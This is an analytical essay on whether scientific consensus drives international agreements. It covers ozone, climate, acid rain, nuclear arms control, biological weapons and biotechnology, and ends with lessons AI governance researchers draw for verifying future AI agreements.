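Dimitrov cautioned that the two cases also differ in costs, power and other respects. A few chemical companies made most of the chemicals that threatened the ozone layer, whereas millions of farmers, loggers and landowners clear forests. The United States pushed hard for the ozone treaty but opposed a forest treaty by the end of the 1990s. Forests also stand on national territory, and governments regard them as theirs to use. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* considers ozone,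 climate and forests together and treats national interests and sovereignty as at least as important as claims about a global common good. The comparison can show that a treaty doesn't require full knowledge of a problem's extent and causes, but with only two cases and at least four differences between them, it can't show that knowledge of shared consequences produced one.

### What experts knew in September 1987

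The science behind the ozone agreement began with two studies that had no regulatory purpose. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could carry chlorine there. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until radiation breaks them apart and releases their chlorine.

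States began negotiating in 1981 and adopted a framework convention in Vienna in 1985, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut anything. Talks on cuts opened in December 1986. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005) describes the evidence at that point. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and had every reason to present the science as solid, but he told the US Senate that the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories". Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decline. The computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them, and at existing emissions they predicted no global loss for at least 20 years.

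The forecasts also depended on economics. Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the models projected ozone levels a century ahead and were very sensitive to the assumed growth of CFC emissions. With growth of 2.5 per cent a year, the projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater than with growth of 1.2 per cent. Over a century, emissions multiply almost twelvefold at the higher rate and a little more than threefold at the lower. Experts who agreed on the chemistry could therefore disagree about the size of the problem because they expected emissions to grow at different rates.

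In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over one Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Popular accounts often treat this "ozone hole" as the reason for the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for example, describes a world "struck with fear". *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) also calls the hole an external shock that sped up the talks, partly through media attention. Dimitrov gives the hole less weight. Benedick supports him on the science, testifying that most experts regarded it as an anomaly during the negotiations because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Both views could be right, because an unexplained hole could frighten voters and ministers even though it could not support an argument about causes.

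The treaty of September 1987 required industrialised states to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. Preliminary results from a large Antarctic expedition arrived about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons (the related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers) were responsible. The scientific consensus that most people remember as the basis for the treaty largely formed after it was signed.

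The panel also found that the models behind the treaty had failed to predict both the hole and the losses elsewhere. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. Chlorine had since reached 3 parts per billion and was still rising, so holding it steady would have made the hole permanent. States responded by agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and the treaty's list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. This sequence fits the claim about consensus much better than the events of 1987 do, because the proof came before the stronger obligations.

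### Did the first treaty rest on consensus?

Haas thinks experts were decisive in the ozone agreement. He based his account on more than 35 interviews and on files from the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme. In his view, a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. Most importantly, it won over the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two had changed their positions, other governments and companies faced a different situation, whatever they believed about ozone.

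This explanation needs much less consensus than the claim suggests. If persuading one powerful state and one company was enough, the beliefs of the other governments hardly mattered at first. The explanation is also somewhat circular because of who counts as a member of the community. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces Haas's list of members, which includes Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, alongside Molina, Rowland and other scientists. If Benedick is a member, then the community influenced American policy almost by definition.

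In *Ozone discourses*, Litfin (1994) denies that the treaty rested on consensual knowledge. In her account, the available science could be interpreted in several ways, and the outcome depended on which interpretation prevailed. She gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", who translate research into terms that policymakers can use. According to a review of the book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), Litfin attributes scientists' influence to their power to persuade, which depends on the strength of competing interpretations and not on the posts scientists hold. Haas's theory, by contrast, gives considerable weight to those posts.

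The growth forecasts show how much framing could matter. A broker could describe the chemistry accurately and still present either a catastrophe, by assuming 2.5 per cent growth and adding up skin cancers over a century, or a minor nuisance, by assuming slower growth and looking only at the next 20 years.

Benedick calls the theories unproven, but he also says that international scientific consensus was essential and that a common body of data and analysis was "the prerequisite for a political solution". The two statements are compatible if scientists agreed on how much anyone knew. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had worked on a nearly 1,100-page assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme convened a meeting to compare different models' predictions for the same set of possible controls. Experts could then agree that CFCs probably destroy ozone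 and that some cuts would help, while remaining very uncertain about the amount.

Litfin is right that the negotiators had no settled account of the problem, and Haas is right that they had more than rival opinions. Litfin's objection weakens the strong version of the claim, in which experts must first establish the facts, more than it weakens a version in which they need only agree on the plausible range and on the direction in which a remedy would work.

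### Substitutes, industry and trade

The European Community was the treaty's main opponent, although it had access to the same research as the United States. Benedick attributes its position to a few large producers, whose executives often sat on official delegations. He says the Americans once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French company Atochem. Britain stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and American chemical manufacturers paid for the team's work instead because they wanted an answer either way.

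American industry had more to gain from a treaty. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the talks opened. Benedick says the coalition's members recognised the growing scientific consensus. They also faced possible regulation at home, because a 1977 law let the US government regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer. If they expected domestic controls, they had good reason to want their foreign competitors to face similar controls.

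Benedick says that the treaty's targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987, so cheap existing substitutes do not fully explain why states signed. But DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the treaty created that market. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced a citrus-based replacement for a CFC used to clean circuit boards. The costs turned out much lower than forecast. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. He objects to accounts in which governments set the rules and industry merely adapts to them.

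Strawberry and tomato growers used the pesticide methyl bromide to sterilise soil, and they had no equally cheap replacement. It fell under the same treaty as other ozone-depleting chemicals, and there was the same consensus that it destroys ozone, but the United States sought exemptions for years after the deadline for phasing it out. This suggests that the cost of the remedy had a large influence of its own.

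The treaty also penalized states that stayed out. Its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them. In the earlier example of ten states, signing cost each state 4 and brought it a benefit of 1, so every state preferred to stay out. If staying out had also meant losing trade worth more than 3, each would have preferred to join. Such trade measures work only when enough large markets have already joined, which is another reason the early conversion of the United States mattered.

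Even so, they did not bring in everyone. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after industrialised countries had set up a fund to pay for the switch. That weakens Dimitrov's explanation a little, because knowledge of shared consequences did not persuade some governments to join until they were offered money. Scientists had shown that thinner ozone would expose every country to more radiation, but these governments still did not regard the danger as theirs.

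### Climate as the hard case

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann points out that governments have failed to control warming despite many decades of research on the link between carbon dioxide and climate, whereas they acted quickly to protect the ozone layer, even though the science developed late. He argues that the two problems are only superficially similar.

Consensus on the causes of climate change has strengthened while states have kept negotiating, so climate also allows a comparison over time. The UN's climate panel wrote in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. In 2013 it called human activity "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal.

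| Agreement | Expert view of the cause at the time | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Human influence expected but not yet detected | Cooperation and reporting |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Balance of evidence suggests human influence | Binding emission targets for industrialised states only |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Human influence extremely likely | Targets that each state chooses for itself |

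Between the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, more states took on emission targets, but states gave up trying to impose binding targets on one another. Obligations therefore became broader and looser as consensus grew. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and it left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than in 2023. In 1990 it emitted about 38 billion tonnes. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and fully meeting every national pledge would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C.

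This is a failure against the goal but not necessarily against what would have happened otherwise. The same report says that projections stood at 3 to 3.5°C when states adopted the Paris Agreement. Putting those figures into the formula for effectiveness, with 1.5°C as the best collective result, gives

E = (2.8 − 3.5) / (1.5 − 3.5) = 0.35

if the higher projection was right, and about 0.13 if the lower one was. Both figures give the agreement credit for the whole improvement. It deserves less than that, because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper for reasons that lie partly outside the agreement.

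Andresen and colleagues attribute such results mainly to politics. They write that when political conflict is strong, effectiveness tends to be low even if scientists have reached consensus. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) collects estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States, which show how different ozone and climate looked to the most powerful government involved.

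| US estimates, billions of dollars | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all members comply | about 3,600 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol, United States acts alone | about 1,400 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all members comply | 12 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, so it had no incentive to free ride. Montreal's benefits to it exceeded the costs by about 170 to 1, while Kyoto's costs would have exceeded the benefits by about 27 to 1. The climate estimates come from models of around 2000 that many economists now think understated the damage from warming. They also partly reflect Kyoto's weakness, since a treaty that covered only some emitters could not prevent much warming. But the gap between the two ratios is so wide that even large errors would leave the incentives pointing in opposite directions.

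The United States led the science on both ozone and climate. Andresen and colleagues credit it with scientific and political leadership on ozone and with a crucial part in launching the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Better science at home therefore cannot explain why it pushed for a treaty on ozone but stayed out of one on climate.

The 2016 Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol helps to separate the effect of cost from that of expert consensus. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the amendment, states agreed to cut HFCs by at least 80 per cent over the following decades. The expert consensus on warming was the same as for carbon dioxide, but states accepted binding cuts to HFCs because few companies made them, alternatives were in sight, and a treaty with a fund and trade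 measures already existed. Climate policy sped up when the remedy was cheap, just as ozone policy slowed down when the remedy for methyl bromide was expensive.

Cost and conflicting interests therefore explain much of the difference between ozone and climate, but consensus still mattered. No government would have agreed to phase out HFCs without believing that they warm the planet, and no one would have negotiated the Framework Convention if scientists had not identified the danger. Andresen and colleagues argue that scientists' warnings are crucial for getting a problem onto the agenda, but need support from campaigners, international organisations and powerful states. For climate, consensus seems to have been enough for governments to conclude and join agreements, but not to accept deep obligations.

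### The Mediterranean and acid rain

In the Mediterranean, the experts and the agreement strengthened each other. Coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975, a convention in 1976, and a protocol on pollution from land, the main source, in 1980. Every coastal state except Albania joined, including enemies such as Israel and its Arab neighbours. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), Haas asked why governments with so little in common adopted similar policies.

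Haas argued that the plan empowered a community of marine scientists and environmental officials. It gave them research money, equipment and contacts abroad, and governments began to consult and employ them. Once in office, they pressed for stricter rules. Algeria had seen pollution control as an obstacle to development, but came to support the plan as these specialists gained influence. Haas thought the case supported his theory better than a theory based on power, because the rules became broader than France, the strongest coastal state, had originally wanted.

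In several countries, though, the experts gained much of their influence after 1975, through the plan itself. This fits the claim that consensus comes before agreement less well than it fits a process in which a shallow agreement builds consensus, which then deepens the agreement.

Acid rain caused by sulphur from British, German and Polish coal fell on lakes and forests in Norway and Sweden, whose scientists were the first to raise the alarm. European and North American states signed a framework convention in 1979. Britain, a large source of sulphur pollution abroad, said the evidence was inconclusive. West Germany also resisted cuts until the early 1980s, when its own forests appeared to be dying. It then became one of the strongest supporters of cuts because it believed it was a victim too, much as Dimitrov's argument would predict.

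The first protocol on sulphur, in 1985, asked every member to cut emissions by the same 30 per cent. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. For the next one, in 1994, European negotiators used a common computer model called RAINS, built at a research institute near Vienna that East and West had founded together. It worked in four steps:

1. It estimated how much sulphur each country emitted and what further cuts would cost there.
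2. It used shared monitoring data to estimate where each country's sulphur came down.
3. It compared the amount that fell on each area with the "critical load", the most that the local soil and water could absorb without lasting damage.
4. It searched for the cheapest set of cuts that would bring deposits closer to the critical loads.

Here is an invented example of what the model could add. A lake district can absorb 4 units of sulphur but receives 10, of which 6 come from country A, 2 from country B and 2 from its own country, C. Removing a unit costs 1 in A, 3 in B and 5 in C. The states want to close half the gap, so they must remove 3 units. If each country cuts by 30 per cent, the total cost is 1.8 + 1.8 + 3 = 6.6. If A makes all the cuts, the total is 3. The model's solution costs less than half as much, but A would have to pay for cuts that protect lakes in C.

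A common model can thus create consensus on all four questions about a problem, including the remedy, and still leave open who should pay. The 1994 protocol set different targets for different countries, and Britain signed it, agreeing to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2010. Andresen and colleagues think growing scientific consensus probably helped make the regime more effective. But Britain accepted the science at about the time when doing so became cheap, because it was replacing coal with inexpensive North Sea gas, which would have reduced its sulphur emissions anyway. The industrial collapse in eastern Europe lowered emissions further.

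### Rating the cases

The ratings below are judgements based on these histories, not scores from a dataset. The first table rates how much experts agreed on the answer to each question when states negotiated the named text.

| Case | How large? | What causes it? | What harm, and for whom? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Forests, 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Low across borders | Low |
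| Climate, 2015 | High | High | High, with unequal harm | Moderate |
| Mediterranean, 1975–80 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Acid rain, 1994 | High | High | High, with unequal harm | High |

The second table rates what followed.

| Case | Conclusion | Participation | Depth | Compliance | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Treaty | Nearly universal, after side payments | Moderate in 1987, high from 1990 | High | Large |
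| Forests | Non-binding texts only | Broad | Very low | Little to comply with | Little sign of any |
| Climate | Treaty | Nearly universal, without the United States | Low | Easy, since states set their own targets | Some, far short of the goal |
| Mediterranean | Treaty | Nearly complete | Low at first | Uneven | Uncertain |
| Acid rain | Treaty | Most of Europe | Fairly high | High | Large, with help from other causes |

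Consensus on the size of a problem predicts very little about whether an agreement succeeds. It was low for ozone, the greatest success, and high for climate. Consensus on cross-border harm is a better predictor, since it was low only for forests, the one case without a treaty. However, climate and acid rain have the same rating for harm, and their treaties still differ in depth. The price of the remedy distinguishes those two cases, and it also distinguishes HFCs from carbon dioxide.

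Five cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when researchers picked most of them because they were famous. But they do show that states can sign a costly treaty before experts have proof, as they did on ozone, and that obligations can stay weak for decades despite overwhelming consensus on causes, as they have on climate.

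## What do weapons and biotechnology agreements show?

Governments build weapons on purpose, often in secret, whereas pollution is an unwanted side effect. A government that learns how dangerous a weapon is may want it more. The two regime databases contain only one weapons regime, so most of the evidence on weapons comes from histories of individual cases.

### The Baruch Plan

Physicists warned of a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. Niels Bohr raised his fears with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a series of warnings that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent their government in 1945. By the end of that year scientists had formed several groups to campaign for international control. Most of them believed that there was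 no defence against the bomb, that other countries would soon learn to make it, and that an arms race would follow.

They also had a remedy, which a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal set out in March 1946, drawing on the work of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants reasoned that the same uranium and plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors who only watched national plants would struggle to tell which purpose they served. They wanted an international authority to own the raw material and do all the dangerous work itself. A state that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant in full view of the others, which would have time to react. As Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so it depended on Washington and Moscow working together.

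The US government adopted the plan with important changes. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the UN on 14 June 1946, added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Williams (2005) calls the proposal revolutionary and quotes Baruch's warning that the delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The American and Soviet governments both called the bomb a danger to everyone, but each asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. A few days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet Union that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before setting up controls.

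Americans also disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, wrote in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20. These estimates directly affected how much the United States would expect to give up in an agreement, because a four-year lead is worth much less than a 20-year lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

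Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control, though it still officially supported the idea. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published in the 1970s, still treats the proposal as a serious attempt. Both accounts can be accurate if the scientists who drafted the plan were sincere and some of the officials who later promoted it were not. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker substitute.

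This failure to agree is strong evidence that expert consensus on a grave hazard is not enough to produce an agreement. But the consensus was largely among Western scientists. Soviet physicists were building a bomb under Stalin and could not join a public debate about it, and historians still know much less about Soviet thinking than about American.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometres away, and one of its crew died that September. Over the next few years scientists traced how fallout from such tests reached people far from the test sites. Strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium, settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones.

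Experts agreed on this chain but not on how much harm very small doses did. Suppose fallout gives 3 billion people the same small dose. If harm stays proportional to dose at such low levels, each person might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and about 30,000 people would die. If the dose is below a threshold under which radiation does no harm, nobody would. The chemist Linus Pauling thought harm was proportional to dose, and in 1958 he gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller considered the danger negligible compared with that from natural radiation and thought that the United States needed the tests.

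In the summer of 1958 a different group of experts, scientists from both Cold War blocs, met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They agreed that a network of about 170 land stations, with some ships, could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. The consensus lasted a few months, until new American tests showed that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions. American physicists also calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The Soviet delegation suspected a political motive and refused to reopen the Geneva findings. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

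The two governments and Britain reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The final talks took less than two weeks.

Concern about fallout gave governments a reason to act, but so did the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which made both leaders want a visible reduction in tension. Both could also keep developing weapons by testing underground. It is hard to say whether the hazard or the means of detection determined the treaty's scope, because the underground tests that were hard to identify also produced little fallout.

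France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Even so, the treaty had a large effect as a health measure. The average person's radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at around a twentieth of the natural background, and by the end of the century it had fallen to a small fraction of that peak. The treaty had very little effect as arms control, since the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

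### Missile defence and the spread of an idea

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted systems that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, is the best-known case in which experts are said to have changed what rival powers wanted. The argument for restricting a defence is counterintuitive, and it is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still fire back with 200, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a shield that stops 200 warheads, it can strike first and escape retaliation. The shield would help little if the state waited, because 800 of the enemy's warheads would get through. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to fire first. To land 200 warheads in retaliation, the victim would need to start with 2,000,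 so the shield would also speed up the arms race.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community developed this way of thinking, that the US government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and that it spread to the Soviet Union and became the seed of the treaty. Unlike Haas's Mediterranean scientists, the community was national, and it consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. The rivals included strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and most senior officers found the new theories "odd". Adler's account therefore requires a group cohesive enough to win the argument at home and a government willing to promote the idea abroad, but not consensus among all experts or between countries at the start.

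The spread to Moscow is the disputed step. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and that limits should apply to offensive ones. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on the opposite reasoning.

The Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957, may partly explain this. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined opponent and set off an arms race. Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences later helped to persuade their government. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks this account against evidence that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista assembled.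 There is good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. Two Americans who knew the head of the Soviet delegation said that he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. The evidence that the scientists then persuaded their leaders is much weaker. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev and to the commission on arms control, but almost no record survives of what they said. Soviet officials did use the American argument, but perhaps only because it was one the Americans would understand.

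The main rival explanation is that both governments had concluded that missile defence was not worth the money. Warheads were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so neither could hope to stay ahead. The US programme had only narrowly survived a Senate vote in 1969. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often use such negotiations to pursue a competitive advantage, and warns against treating the talks themselves as a sign of cooperation.

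Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have given up on the technology, in which case they would have signed without the scientists' warnings, or they may still have been hopeful about it, in which case the warnings were probably crucial. But the belief that a shield won't work is also a causal belief, and American scientists had been pressing it on their Soviet colleagues since 1964. If that belief persuaded Moscow, Adler is wrong about which idea mattered but may still be right that ideas spread from one country to the other.

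The treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites, and from 1974 to one. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. Meanwhile both countries fitted their missiles with multiple warheads, so the offensive arms race continued without the defences that were supposed to be driving it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the treaty, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, allowed members to leave if they disclosed the extraordinary events that had caused them to do so. The United States left in 2002, citing the danger of attack by terrorists and smaller hostile states. The consensus behind the treaty had been based on two huge arsenals. A defence that can stop 200 warheads is much more useful against a country with only five, and the consensus no longer restrained American officials once they were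 concerned about such a country.

### Germs, and a belief that may have been false

The public case against biological weapons in the late 1960s was that they had little military use because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect the side that used them. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on such weapons when Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a separate ban in 1971.

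The biologist Matthew Meselson had also privately warned the White House that germ weapons could become a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, which would help poorer states more than the United States. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs effectively across large areas. "Low military value" thus meant low value to a state with a nuclear arsenal. That judgement was about interests as much as the hazard, and it could support a treaty only while the other nuclear powers judged their own interests the same way.

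The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has no inspection procedure. The shared judgement that the weapons were nearly useless also made verification seem unnecessary, because a state that cheated would gain almost nothing.

The Soviet Union began a secret biological weapons programme in 1973. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and other members of the treaty had no right to inspect the site. The scale of the programme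 became clear only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

The Soviet leaders who approved this work can't have believed that biological weapons were useless. According to former insiders, prominent Soviet biologists had told them that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better ones. Many in the programme also assumed that the Americans were hiding a similar programme. Experts therefore influenced Soviet policy towards making the weapons. A researcher who coded the two governments' speeches in 1972 would have found a high degree of consensus on the hazard, but the Soviet budget a few years later would have shown very little.

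Later attempts to strengthen the convention made limited progress. Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. An expert group began to examine possible verification measures in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. An American ambassador said that cheats could still hide their work at sites they were not required to declare, and officials worried about exposing companies' confidential information. Governments agreed more about the danger of biological weapons than they had in 1972, but they still could not agree on how to verify compliance.

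### Asilomar and Cartagena

Biologists at first dealt with another hazard of the 1970s without involving states. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the experiments.

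They disagreed about how dangerous the work was. No one had evidence of harm, and some participants, including James Watson, thought the concern was excessive. But the majority agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, with sealed laboratories for some work, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a continued pause for the most worrying cases. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the American laboratories it funded, and several other countries adopted similar ones. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

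Asilomar worked without a treaty partly because the people who agreed on the rules also ran the experiments, and most of them depended on a few public funders who could enforce those rules. They also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological warfare. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was starting to put the same techniques to military use, which no rule on laboratory containment could have prevented.

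By the 1990s genetically modified crops were being sold commercially, and the debate had shifted from laboratory safety to trade. Many molecular biologists saw these crops as no riskier in principle than conventionally bred ones, but some ecologists worried that modified genes would spread to wild plants. Governments' positions depended largely on what their countries exported. The United States, Canada, Argentina and three other exporters, known as the Miami Group, wanted few restrictions. Most developing countries wanted strict ones, and the European Union, whose voters distrusted the crops, wanted the right to refuse imports. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999 after the Miami Group rejected the draft agreement.

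Eleven months later in Montreal the same governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. None of the camps had converted the others. The protocol instead sets out who decides, and how:

1. Before the first shipment of a modified organism that someone will release into the environment, such as seed, the exporter must notify the importing country.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and assesses the risk.
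3. Within 270 days it approves the import, refuses it, or asks for more information or time. Silence does not count as consent.
4. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain. This is a form of the precautionary principle, under which a government need not wait for proof of harm before it acts.

Exporters won concessions in return. Grain for food or animal feed, which makes up most of the trade, follows a much lighter procedure, and medicines for people are largely exempt. The negotiators wrote in the preamble that the protocol neither changed existing obligations under trade law nor was subordinate to them, which allowed both sides to claim victory.

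More than 170 parties have joined since, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. In 2003 the first three challenged European delays in approving modified crops at the World Trade Organization. They won in 2006, and the panel declined to apply the protocol because not all the parties to the dispute belonged to it. States can therefore reach an agreement without consensus on a hazard if the rules let each state act on its own beliefs. But such rules do little to make states act more alike, and the governments with the most to lose can stay out.

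### What AI researchers take from these cases

Researchers on AI governance have drawn far more on the nuclear cases than on Asilomar or Cartagena. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many praise the ambition of the 1946 proposals, and one group revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. The most common lesson from the Baruch Plan is a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that seems to do the same. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an understanding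 of what "AI stability" would mean. This is close to Adler's account of the ABM Treaty, except that no government has yet adopted a theory of AI stability as its negotiating position.

Several of the works that Hatz reviews argue that the comparison is weak because governments lack consensus on AI risks, whereas Hiroshima produced a unified response. The difference is real, but the history of 1946 suggests that it matters less than these works imply. Governments had seen two cities destroyed and still failed to agree within a year and a half. More consensus on the danger of AI might lead governments to negotiate without bringing them much closer to an agreement than Baruch and Gromyko came.

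Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, list differences that make AI harder to control:

- Private companies do most of the development, while states owned the early nuclear industry.
- AI already earns money across the economy, so limits on it cost more.
- The danger of accidents is subtler and depends more on theory.
- A state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more, but AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful.

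The last of these bears directly on the ABM case. American strategists could tell the Soviet Union that beyond a certain point, extra capability added no safety. Without such a plateau, the argument for mutual restraint is much weaker. Some of the differences favour agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests were less completely opposed. The claim about interests seemed easier to defend in 2021 than it does now, after several more years of rivalry over chips.

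Wasil and colleagues conclude, mainly from the Biological Weapons Convention, that any AI agreement will need strong verification because governments will be tempted to cheat on something so valuable. Many of the writers in Hatz's review expect verification to fail because software is easy to copy and hide. Baker, also reviewed there, is more optimistic and thinks verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before if states monitor specialised chips instead of programs. Governments took a similar approach in 1963, when they banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. Monitoring chips has limits, because chips give off no radiation that inspectors could detect, and controlling them achieves much less once someone has released a model trained on them.

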